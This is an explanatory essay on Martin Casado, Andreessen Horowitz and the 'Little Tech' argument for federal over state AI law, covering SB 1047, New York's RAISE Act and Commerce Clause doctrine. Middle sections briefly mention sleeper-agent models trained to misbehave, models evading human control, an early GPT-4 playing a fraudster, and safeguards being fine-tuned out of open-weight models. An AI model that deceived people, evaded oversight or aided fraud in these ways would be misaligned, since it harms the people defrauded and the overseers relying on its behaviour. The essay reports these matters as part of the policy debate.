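# Martin Casado, Andreessen Horowitz and the "Little Tech" case for federal over state AI law

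## Martin Casado, Andreessen Horowitz and the idea of Little Tech

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. He is one of the firm's most prominent voices on AI regulation. The firm holds that Congress, not state legislatures, should decide how companies may build AI models. It makes this case on behalf of startups, for which it coined the term "Little Tech". However, Casado's colleagues signed the firm's main papers on federal and state law, so his statements should be distinguished from the firm's.

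### From networking to AI investing

Before becoming an investor, Casado worked in networking and security. He began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where he worked on large simulations for the Department of Defense and then on networking and cybersecurity with the intelligence agencies. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he helped start software-defined networking, which moves decisions about where to send traffic from individual switches and routers to a separate program, so an operator can change the whole network from one place. He co-founded a company based on the idea, Nicira, which VMware bought in 2012 for $1.26 billion. According to a16z's profile, *Martin Casado*, he then ran VMware's networking and security business until its sales reached a rate of $600 million a year.

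The firm had known him for most of that time. In *Martin Casado*, the post announcing Casado's hiring, Andreessen (2016) recalls a first meeting in 2009, when Casado was pitching Nicira. The firm became Nicira's first institutional investor, so it had backed Casado as a founder before it hired him as an investor.

He now leads the firm's infrastructure practice, which invests in the layer that other software runs on, including databases, security, developer tools and, increasingly, AI models. In mid-2026 his board seats included Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, the image-generation company Ideogram, and World Labs, the startup of the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Two of his team's investments paid off within four days that August, when SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies'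 models. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* put the amount a16z stood to gain from the two deals at over $8 billion. Casado declined personal credit. "I've done almost 200 deals," he told Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, adding that he could not think of one in which other people had not been essential. Later that month the firm raised $1.1 billion for chips, memory, networking gear and robots, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*. Casado co-wrote the announcement.

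Other people at a16z handle law and lobbying, and the firm's *AI Policy* page names three of them. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, oversees legal, compliance and government affairs. Matt Perault, the head of AI policy, sets the firm's position on AI and helps its portfolio companies with the rules they face. He once led global policy development at Facebook, according to a16z's *Matt Perault* page. Collin McCune heads government affairs and is the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cites current and former aides who said the firm is regularly the first outsider that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff call when they consider moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

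### The Little Tech Agenda

The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published their political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*, on July 5, 2024. They define Little Tech as tech startups, in contrast to "Big Tech incumbents", and assert that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech".

Andreessen and Horowitz argue that a startup's only advantage over established companies is that it starts from scratch. The established companies have the brand, the customers, the money and influence over government. Although they were once startups themselves, they seek laws that they can afford to obey and newcomers cannot, which economists call regulatory capture. As a result, they say, fewer startups survive, productivity grows more slowly, living standards stall, and politics becomes a fight over how to divide a fixed sum. As evidence, Andreessen and Horowitz cite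 productivity growth, which is lower now than before the 1970s despite the computer and the internet. This is weak evidence because the figure covers the whole economy over half a century. It cannot show that capture caused the slowdown, let alone that rules on AI would deepen it.

Andreessen Horowitz promises to support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work with those in between, regardless of their party or their views on other issues. It also promises to stay out of political fights that do not directly concern startups.

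The founders complain of regulators' treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, pressure on banks to drop certain startups, obstacles to selling startups to big companies, defence purchasing that favours incumbents, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. These are complaints about federal policies and agencies, and the list does not include state AI law. The firm says it first wrote about the roles of Congress and the states in early 2025, when it saw states introducing bills on how developers build models. Donald Trump, whom both founders had backed, had also just returned to the White House. The firm therefore adopted the "Little Tech" label before it argued for federal over state law. When it did make that argument, it was asking for leadership from the same federal government that the founders had described a few months earlier as the main source of the trouble.

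### Preemption, and the line between development and use

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, as the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution requires where the two conflict. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, a panel discussion that Perault led, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem distinguished three forms of preemption.

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that states may not pass or enforce certain laws. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, contains such a clause, and it defeats state claims that are inconsistent with it.
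- **Conflict preemption:** a person cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law undermines what the federal law is for. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected state-law claims against makers of generic drugs on this ground. Federal law obliged them to copy the brand-name label, and state law would have obliged them to strengthen it.
- **Field preemption:** federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room, even for laws that agree with it. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that Arizona could not make it a state crime to break the federal rules on registering foreigners.

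Kedem also used Section 230 to argue that Congress could override state AI transparency laws without passing a federal one. Section 230 displaces parts of tort and contract law, though it is neither a tort law nor a contract law itself. Whether Congress should replace the laws it removes is a political question. Courts presume that states may make their own laws, so Kedem advised Congress to state its wishes clearly.

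A moratorium is express preemption with a time limit. The original version of the one Congress considered in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. William Jay, another lawyer on the panel, explained that such a ban is not unlawful on its face because Congress may forbid states to pass a kind of law, though it may not order them to pass one or make their officials enforce federal rules. He thought a ban's breadth could make it vulnerable. States have long regulated medicine, for instance, and a blanket ban might be challenged if it applied to a state's malpractice standard for doctors who rely on AI for a diagnosis.

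The firm wants to override only some state AI laws. It distinguishes development, meaning how a company designs, trains and releases a model, from use, meaning what people do with it. Perault and McCune (2025) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that the law should regulate harmful use and leave model development alone. The firm reads the Constitution as letting states police harmful conduct within their borders while Congress governs the national market. A state could therefore prosecute a swindler who clones a voice to empty a bank account, but a state that tells a developer how to test the model that produced the voice has in effect set a rule for the whole country.

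California's SB 1047 was a development rule of this sort. It would have required the makers of large-scale models to run safety tests and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. Casado campaigned against it and called it the worst of the many AI bills then in circulation because it made developers liable. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) reports Casado's objection that this kind of liability would be like policing software developers and would break with "30 to 40 years of policy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

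Some AI laws clearly regulate use and others clearly regulate development, but some are hard to classify. For example, a law against chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves concerns a product in use, but a developer may be able to obey it only by training the model differently. How much a state may still regulate depends on who decides how to classify such laws.

### Whom the label speaks for

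Critics doubted from the first week that the agenda was mainly meant to help startups. *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) describes a16z's partners as financial managers who spend money on politics to raise the value of their investments. They hold cryptocurrency and AI companies, and want self-regulation for the cryptocurrency industry and a hands-off policy for AI. Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, adds that they oppose Big Tech only where it competes with their portfolio, and are happy to have it buy their startups.

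That last charge can be tested against Casado's own record. His profile lists eight companies whose boards he used to sit on. The security-key maker Yubico went public, and companies including Nvidia, Cisco and Databricks bought the other seven. These sales are not improper, and a founder may be delighted to sell. But a startup that sells itself to an incumbent stops competing as an independent company, while its investors collect their return. When Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators block such sales, they are defending the interests of startups' owners, whereas the rest of their agenda defends startups' ability to compete. Those two aims often coincide, but they can conflict over mergers.

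Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, criticises the firm on different grounds. His organisation, The Midas Project, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, chosen for their notoriety, and found companion apps linked to suicide, a platform that hosted thousands of deepfake models, and a company that sells help with cheating in interviews. Because the survey selected the worst cases, it reveals little about the portfolio as a whole. But nearly all of these harms arise from the use of AI rather than its development, and the firm's stated position leaves harms of use to the states, so state laws that it accepts in principle would apply to companies in its own portfolio.

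Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years, and Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), calls Meta the "most anti-little tech company around". A director owes a duty to the company's shareholders, so one of the two men who speak for Little Tech has a formal obligation to one of its largest rivals. His board seat does not establish what he thinks about any particular bill. Meta has in the past released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and startups have built on them, so a rule against such releases would have hurt both.

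On November 1, 2024 the two founders signed a joint statement, *AI for startups*, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They write that Little Tech and Big Tech can work together on public policy. They want regulation to focus on "the application and misuse of technology", and only where its benefits outweigh its costs, including the cost of paperwork to startups. They defend open-source models and a "right to learn" under copyright law, meaning that developers may train models on published work. They also ask something of companies like Microsoft, saying that developers should be free to choose among models and that regulators should not favour any one platform.

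Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the agenda of four months earlier, which described incumbents as seeking rules to keep startups out. In the statement, Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents, endorses the startups' central demand that the law regulate misuse rather than development. Either Microsoft saw no advantage in heavy rules, in which case the regulatory capture argument does not apply to every incumbent, or light rules on development suit large and small companies alike. In both cases, "Little Tech" is too narrow a name for those who stand to gain.

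The firm's holdings have since moved in the same direction. In March 2026 a16z helped lead a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, according to OpenAI (2026), which did not give the size of the firm's share. a16z first invested in SpaceX in 2023, when the company was worth $137 billion, according to *Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor, and the biggest VC winners* (Garfinkle, 2026). SpaceX was worth nearly $1.8 trillion when it went public in June 2026. The Next Web put a16z's stake that month at more than $10 billion, the firm's biggest return ever, though only on paper, because large shareholders usually cannot sell all their shares when a company goes public.

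SpaceX is also an AI company. It bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, and PitchBook counts a16z among the few investors that had backed SpaceX, xAI and Cursor. a16z led an early round in Cursor at a valuation of $400 million. By April 2026 it was Cursor's largest outside shareholder, with roughly 10%, worth about $6 billion at the price SpaceX offered, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX's Cursor Bid* (2026). SpaceX paid in its own shares, so a16z's stake in one of Casado's startups became a larger stake in one of the biggest spenders in AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reports that SpaceX's AI division had spent $15.83 billion on capital investment in the second quarter alone.

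Andreessen and Horowitz never set a size at which a startup stops being little, and they cited SpaceX and Tesla as proof that greatness "starts in a garage". The label can cover both new startups and companies that have grown that large, but using it so broadly makes it somewhat less meaningful.

The best reply on the firm's behalf is that it invests for the long term. Venture funds commonly tie up their investors' money for ten years, and some for nearly twenty. Such a long-term investor gains little from a product that the public comes to distrust, and it needs a market that stays open to companies nobody has founded yet. This is partly right, because a firm that backs newcomers has a lasting reason to fear rules that only incumbents can meet, and most of a16z's investments are still in young companies. But the recent AI money came quickly. Dotan reports that OpenRouter returned more than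 fifty times the investment in two years. SpaceX went public three years after the firm bought in. A long-term fund can still sell early, and a large stake in OpenAI gives its owner a reason to like the market as it is.

Financial interest does not make an argument wrong, and Casado has granted that a venture capitalist has a bias. A more useful test is a rule that burdens the largest developers and spares the rest, because the interests of Little Tech and of the firm's biggest holdings could differ on it. SB 1047 came close to being such a rule, since it applied to the makers of large-scale models. Startups could still have had reason to worry if liability had led those makers to stop releasing models that smaller companies build on. But the objection Casado gave Brice was to developer liability itself, and accepting it would protect developers of any size.

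## What Casado has said about the 2023 executive order and AI risk

### The order and the letter

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI of about 20,000 words. Two provisions alarmed Andreessen Horowitz. One required developers to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations and report the results of their safety tests. The other directed the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and consider policies specific to them. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), an AI + a16z podcast recorded with Casado and Perault, the firm's legal chief, Ramaswamy, called the order the firm's "big eye opener". He said officials were proposing to regulate computing power and were questioning the value of open-source software for the first time.

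On November 3 Casado publicized a letter to Biden in which the firm and its allies objected that the order's definition of the models it covered was too broad and that the order endangered open-source AI. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

Other supporters of open models were less alarmed by the order. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani judged it good news on balance. They thought serious liability for developers would amount to a ban on releasing weights, but the order imposed no liability and no licensing. Every open model at the time fell well below the reporting threshold. They shared some of the firm's worries, however. The threshold was a placeholder that the Commerce Department could revise, and a register of large models might lead to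 licensing.

Narayanan and colleagues also doubted that computing power, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could predict how dangerous a particular model would be, but they thought that the reports, taken together, could still give the government a better picture of the risks. Casado made a much stronger claim, without giving evidence for it, when he told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in mid-2024 that "there's no correlation between danger and compute," in Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*.

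The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz was blunter about motives, telling Axios in February 2024 that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". In July 2024, the Commerce Department recommended against restricting open weights for the time being and advised the government to collect evidence and watch for risks, so that it could act later if they grew. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before it had led to any restriction on open models.

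### The Senate statement

On December 6, a month after the letter, Casado took part in one of the private forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised for senators. The subject was doomsday scenarios. His *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) lists what he considers the greatest technological risks of the AI era, all of them risks of reacting badly to AI. He warns against "doomerism", limits on open source, and regulation that makes the United States lose its lead over China. He also names cybersecurity and consumer data protection as real problems, but mainly to say that talk of extinction distracts from them.

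Casado gives three arguments for open source:

- **Security:** when anyone can read a program's code, many people look for its flaws and the flaws get fixed sooner. In closed systems they can go unnoticed for a long time.
- **Competition:** heavy rules would leave the future of AI to a few large corporations, which could use their power to manipulate the public. Open models let many more people take part in building and adapting the technology.
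- **Research:** universities can rarely afford to train large models, so without open ones academics would be shut out.

The research argument is the strongest. Labenz, who is more worried about AI than Casado is, told him that even supporters of SB 1047 considered Meta's release of its Llama 3 model good for safety, because it gave more people a model to study. The security argument is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can find mistakes in Linux by reading its source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and a programmer can learn almost nothing about what the model will do by reading them, though outsiders can still test an open model.

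Casado argues that losing momentum in AI would weaken the United States relative to China, both in hard power, through cyber operations and warfare, and in soft power, because the leading country will set global norms. He also thinks incumbents would exploit any licensing system to push out startups. His firm's founders made the same regulatory capture argument seven months later in their Little Tech agenda.

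### The black box claim

Casado anticipated the objection about unreadable weights. He told the senators that people who want safety rules often point out that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain, but that recent advances "have now solved this problem". His security argument would apply to models as well as to code if this claim were true, but it was false. The November letter to Biden had contained nearly the same sentence, and Andreessen Horowitz later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament.

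*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects the responses. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team studying how models work internally, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack admitted that he "hadn't proofread" the letter he had signed, and called the claim "clearly incorrect". Casado also later acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. The site accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, so its authors firmly oppose Casado's position. They say that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

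Casado's later remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim. When Labenz raised the possibility of "sleeper agents", models secretly trained to misbehave in certain circumstances, Casado replied that ordinary software has the same problem. Nobody can determine in general what a compiled program will do, he said, and it is "the same thing for models". This is a reasonable defence of treating AI like other software, but it assumes that people cannot fully inspect a model, and six months earlier he had told the Senate that they could.

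Researchers in the field of interpretability try to open the black box by finding patterns in the numbers a model computes and working out what they represent. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a success from 2024. A small version of Llama said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce found that parts of the model associated with dates and Bible verses were active as it answered, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. The example supports Casado's argument about research, because they could do this only after Meta had released the weights, but it also shows how far the problem was from solved.

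*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) set out what the field still could not do. Its contributors included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the kind of companies whose advances were said to have settled the matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same year that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*). By late 2026 understanding had improved but was still well short of what Casado had claimed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now help Anthropic monitor its systems,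 but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### The comparison with the internet

In 2024 Casado relied less on the merits of open source and more on history. In *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024), he told Young that the internet had brought new dangers that "actually don't exist with AI". One was asymmetry, meaning that the more a country relied on computer networks, the more it had to lose in an attack, so the United States was more exposed than a terrorist group with no infrastructure. Another was exponential growth, which could spread a problem everywhere before anyone controlled it. He also distanced himself from investors who think free markets solve everything, calling himself "a huge believer in the government".

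He made the case at more length to Labenz. Early internet worms took down computers, including some in hospitals. Yet after years of debate, the government regulated what people did with the internet and left the underlying technology open. Casado argued that AI deserved the same treatment, especially because its dangers were still theoretical. He would hold people responsible for building a model specifically for crime, but not for what criminals do with a general-purpose model they built.

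Labenz pressed Casado on companies that sell AI agents that phone people and hold whole conversations by themselves. He argued that such a company should make its system refuse plainly criminal requests. Casado called that "totally fair", but narrowed his agreement to products whose main use is criminal. A calling service, like the chatbots that encourage self-harm, is hard to classify as a matter of development or of use.

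Casado's position rests on his belief that language models learn the structure of text people have written and produce something like its average, so they handle common cases well and rare ones badly. He gave the example of an IT helpdesk chatbot that answers 90% of requests, most of them password resets. People still have to handle the rest, which differ from one another. He drew the same lesson from self-driving cars, whose economics were still worse than Uber's after investors had spent close to $100 billion on them. Labenz replied that biological models seemed to learn patterns nobody had taught them, and cited a recent result in which GPT-4 found and exploited unknown software flaws. Casado complained that such debates had become "anecdotal whack a mole", with a new example each time and no theory behind it.

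Casado told Labenz that once the fight over regulation ended, he would happily never say another word about it. In December 2024, after the veto of SB 1047, he told Brice that a venture capitalist has a bias: "So I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation." He said he had been driving it during the SB 1047 fight and hoped that academics and technologists would take over.

### Marginal risk

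Four days later Fortune published his fullest statement on the subject, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024). Marginal risk usually means the risk a technology adds to what existing technology already poses. Casado defines it more narrowly, as a new class of risk that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy to handle it". A tool that doubled the number of successful frauds would add marginal risk under the usual definition but might add none under Casado's, because fraud is an old kind of crime that the law already deals with.

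Casado argues that AI systems are computer systems, so decades of policy on computers already apply to them. Some of that policy worked, such as police task forces on internet crimes against children, and some failed, such as attempts to put back doors in phones and encryption. Researchers do not yet know what AI adds to the risk, and without understanding this, governments cannot know whether a new rule addresses the right problem. Casado concludes that they should keep the existing rules and hold off on new kinds until they do understand it, and that the best policy may be to "invest aggressively in AI".

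He gives two examples of fears he considers misplaced. In 2019 many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but he said far more powerful models had since been in public use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People also predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, and he said he had not seen one meaningful example.

Both predictions do seem to have been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster, but they are weaker evidence about later models. GPT-2 was harmless largely because it was weak. The stronger models that followed had safeguards, so their record does not show how they would have behaved without that protection. Labenz had tested an early version of GPT-4 that readily played a fraudster coaxing personal details out of a victim. OpenAI needed several more versions to make the model refuse.

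Casado said that while he was in Japan, someone telephoned his father, imitated Casado's voice, and claimed to be in prison and need $10,000. Casado first blamed a deepfake, but the police told him that they knew the gang and that the caller was a person muffling his own voice. The story supports his point well, because people blamed AI for a crime that did not need it. But it leaves open how many more such calls a gang could make with software that clones any voice, which a regulator would want to know.

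Casado says that leading academics had already proposed a focus on marginal risk, and he often cites Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who calls it an open research question. But according to Brice, the proposal Song wrote with others also asks for more transparency about how companies design and develop AI. Fei-Fei Li, whose company has Casado on its board, also signed it. These experts share his view of the evidence but still want developers to disclose more, partly to improve that evidence. Biden's reporting requirement could have served that purpose, and a government that may act only once it understands the risk needs some way to learn about it.

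The other difficulty is that Casado concedes that export restrictions on computer chips have had "limited but likely positive outcomes". These restrictions limit who can build powerful AI systems, regardless of what the builders intend to do with them. He therefore accepts at least one policy that applies before anyone has misused a system.

### The podcasts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Casado and Anjney Midha, another partner at the firm, talked with Erik Torenberg in *The State of American AI Policy* (2025) about what looked like a victory, Washington's move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". In its summary, the firm contrasts executive orders that "chilled innovation" with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which it praises for favouring science and open source. a16z's video of the conversation, *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), opens with a speaker saying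 that any departure from 40 years of policy needs "a pretty damn good reason".

In the January 2026 podcast, Casado was more open to regulating development than his firm's slogans suggest. "Maybe you do want to regulate, maybe you do," he said of building AI systems, but lawmakers would first have to know what AI adds to the risk. He thought uncertainty was doing more damage than any particular rule. He said another investor had just withdrawn an offer to a startup because of doubts about regulation, and that losing the offer would probably kill the company. Engineers he tried to hire for startups also kept asking him about regulation.

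He blamed the same uncertainty for China's lead in open models. He estimated that among startups that pitch to him and use open models, 80% use Chinese ones. A Chinese developer could keep its best model to itself for six months before releasing it, and American startups that depended on it would always be behind. But Casado also gave another explanation, that the leader in a technology usually keeps its products closed and the runner-up opens its own to catch up. If so, the leading American companies would have had reason to keep their best models closed even if nobody had proposed any rules. His most specific legal example was American companies' fear of copyright lawsuits over their training data. Copyright is federal law, so overriding state AI laws would not remove that fear.

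### What would count as evidence

Casado has described what would change his mind. In 2024 he told Labenz that he would favour action against a single mechanism with "massive destructive power", such as a nuclear weapon or something biological that copies itself, once somebody had shown it outside a thought experiment. In January 2026 he gave the example of a system that its makers could not contain. If someone demonstrated a danger that "doesn't exist with today's computer system", he said, "then you may have the conversation" about regulating development.

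Three months later Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped to find flaws in practice.

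This is marginal risk in the ordinary sense of the term, because an outside group compared the model with earlier ones and found that it could do more harm. The finding also counts against Casado's view that language models only do well on common cases, since attacking a newly found flaw means doing something that nobody has written down. It is less clear that this is marginal risk by Casado's own definition. Breaking into computers is an old crime with its own laws, and the trend would have reached the same level of ability seven months later. Hacking better than its predecessors also does not make the model impossible to contain.

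Casado could also point out that this looks like GPT-2 again. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, but with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. As Narayanan and colleagues wrote in 2023, bad actors can "fine tune away the alignment". They also expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because software companies can find and fix flaws before they ship a product. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders that head start. Casado does not object to companies taking such steps voluntarily. A law on how AI is used could punish a hacker after an attack, but it could not require the next developer to give defenders the same head start.

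The standard is therefore very hard to meet before serious harm has occurred. Casado says the internet did bring new classes of risk, and that attacks proved it, yet he thinks the government was right to leave the technology alone even then. Given evidence of marginal risk, he would discuss rules on development, but he would not necessarily support one.

### Casado on preemption

Casado does not appear to have said publicly whether Congress should override state AI laws. He did not raise the question in his Senate statement. In Fortune he noted that hundreds of AI bills were circulating in the states, but did not ask Congress to displace them. The a16z chapter list for the August 2025 podcast includes SB 1047 and marginal risk but has no entry on preemption or the moratorium. In January 2026 Ramaswamy brought up the roughly 1,200 state bills and said that some new laws on harmful use would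 come from the states and others from Congress. Casado's reply was about open source and copyright.

His argument doesn't settle the matter either. He opposed both Biden's federal order and California's SB 1047, objecting that they regulated the technology itself. A federal law that copied SB 1047 would be just as objectionable on those grounds. In *Who Regulates AI?* and elsewhere, Ramaswamy and Perault, rather than Casado, make a16z's case that Congress should decide.

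## The legal and economic argument for one national law on AI models

### Congress for models, states for misuse

Andreessen Horowitz set out its view of federal and state roles in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), published on February 4, 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that some policymakers compared to Sputnik. Perault proposed that Congress make any laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models and settle who is liable for their output. States would continue to enforce their criminal, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust laws against people who use AI to break them. "Performance" could also cover what a chatbot tells its users, so this wording could give Congress more power than the firm's usual distinction between development and use suggests.

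Perault's main concern was a patchwork of different state laws applying to the same product. A large company can assign some of its hundreds of lawyers to the problem, but a startup may have no lawyer and must take engineers off its product to make the changes each state requires.

Perault also raised the idea of a moratorium, months before Congress took one up. A bipartisan House task force had discussed suspending state regulation for a set period while researchers gathered evidence. He described this as an option and mentioned only its advantages: the country would have a single approach while the technology was young, and states could still regulate later. He proposed no federal rule to cover developers in the meantime.

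### The nine-point plan

Andreessen Horowitz released its nine-point plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, on December 17, 2025, the week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. Four of the points concern training workers, computing and energy, research, and the government's own use of AI. The other five deal with regulation. Existing law would apply in full to crimes and discrimination committed with AI, and children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use it. A federal office might test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control, but the plan does not require developers to submit their models.

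Congress would reserve model development for itself and confirm that states may regulate use and hear injury claims. In place of state transparency laws, developers of base models would publish a short list of "AI model facts", which the firm compares to a nutrition label:

- who built the model
- when it came out, and what period its training data covers
- what it is for, and whether it handles text, images or other kinds of input and output
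- which languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

Less powerful models would be exempt, but the firm does not specify the threshold. None of the five items concerns safety, and a developer could complete the label without saying whether it had tested the model.

### The constitutional argument

The firm also contends that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even if Congress never acts. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on state laws that interfere with that commerce, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, explain its three rules. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, regulate conduct wholly outside its borders, or burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared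 with the local benefits. Courts call the last test Pike balancing, after a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Few AI laws favour local companies, so Perault and Ramaswamy rely on the other two rules.

In an older case, the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa safety law that banned 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Hauliers had to drive around the state or move their loads to smaller trucks. The Court found the disruption severe and did not believe that the 55-foot trailers Iowa allowed were any safer. The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina described the case in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, another panel that Perault led, and said that courts look for "red flags" of this sort. Perault and Ramaswamy make a similar complaint about state AI laws, saying that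 the costs fall on developers all over the country while the required protocols and audits do little to make anyone safer.

The main obstacle to their argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the pigs lived. Farmers in other states objected that they would have to rebuild their operations, and four justices pointed to an expected price increase of 9.2%. The Court upheld the law anyway. Farmers could convert all their barns, convert some of them, or stop selling in California.

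The justices disagreed about why. Three wanted to abandon Pike balancing and six wanted to keep it. According to Mezzina, only four accepted that a business suffers no real burden if it can change its methods, and five rejected this. The rule for interpreting divided decisions may still require lower courts to follow the four. Perault and Ramaswamy attribute the finding of too little burden to a majority, which makes the case look worse for their side than it was.

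*Ross* also narrowed the rule against regulating conduct in other states. California had regulated a sale inside its borders, and the effects on farms in other states did not make that unlawful. Mezzina thought the answer might differ if California had made it illegal to raise pigs cruelly anywhere, provided the pork later reached California. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law that controlled what manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states for drugs later sold in Minnesota.

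### A Seattle startup in New York

Suppose a startup in Seattle with no office or customers in New York releases an open-weight model, and a company in Manhattan downloads it to build a product. Does New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to the startup?

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, then signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers only "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text published by the New York State Legislature. The version Hochul first signed paired that figure with a computing cost of over $100 million, according to a summary on JD Supra, which gives an idea of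 the scale. Most startups never train models that large, so the act does not apply to them.

It is less clear whether the act covers a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's giant model. The act counts the computing used in both the original training and the fine-tuning, so a small modification could produce a new frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". The startup is therefore probably exempt, though a cautious lawyer would want New York to confirm it.

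If the Seattle startup did train a frontier model from scratch, its location would not protect it, because the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, where the Manhattan company is operating this one. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a developer can come under New York law through a stranger's actions, and a licence that forbade use in New York would be easy to ignore.

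The startup's duties would be light, however, as long as its annual revenue stayed at or below $500 million. It would have to publish a report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. This list is almost the same as a16z's model facts. The startup would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it failed to do these things, the act's large penalties would not apply, because they are only for developers above the revenue line. New York's financial regulator can add requirements, however.

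The startup could sue, but it would have no discrimination claim, since New York treats its own developers the same way. Its best argument would be that the duty to publish arises when it releases a model in Seattle. That would make the act more like Mezzina's hypothetical law on raising pigs than the real one on selling pork. A court could avoid the problem by reading the act to cover only releases aimed at New York. Allon Kedem, another panelist, said courts often interpret state laws narrowly for this reason.

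Under Pike balancing, the startup could fairly argue that it has fewer options than a pork farmer, because it cannot leave New York's market, make a separate New York version of a file that anyone may copy, or raise the price of something it gives away. But the burden it cannot avoid is small, consisting of a page of facts and an occasional report. The startup would have to show that this burden clearly exceeds any benefit to New Yorkers, and it would probably lose.

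Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before the bill was amended, when it could also have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act contains no such ban, which would have been a far heavier burden for open-weight developers. Even the earlier bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so it was unlikely to affect many startups.

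### Which companies the state laws reach

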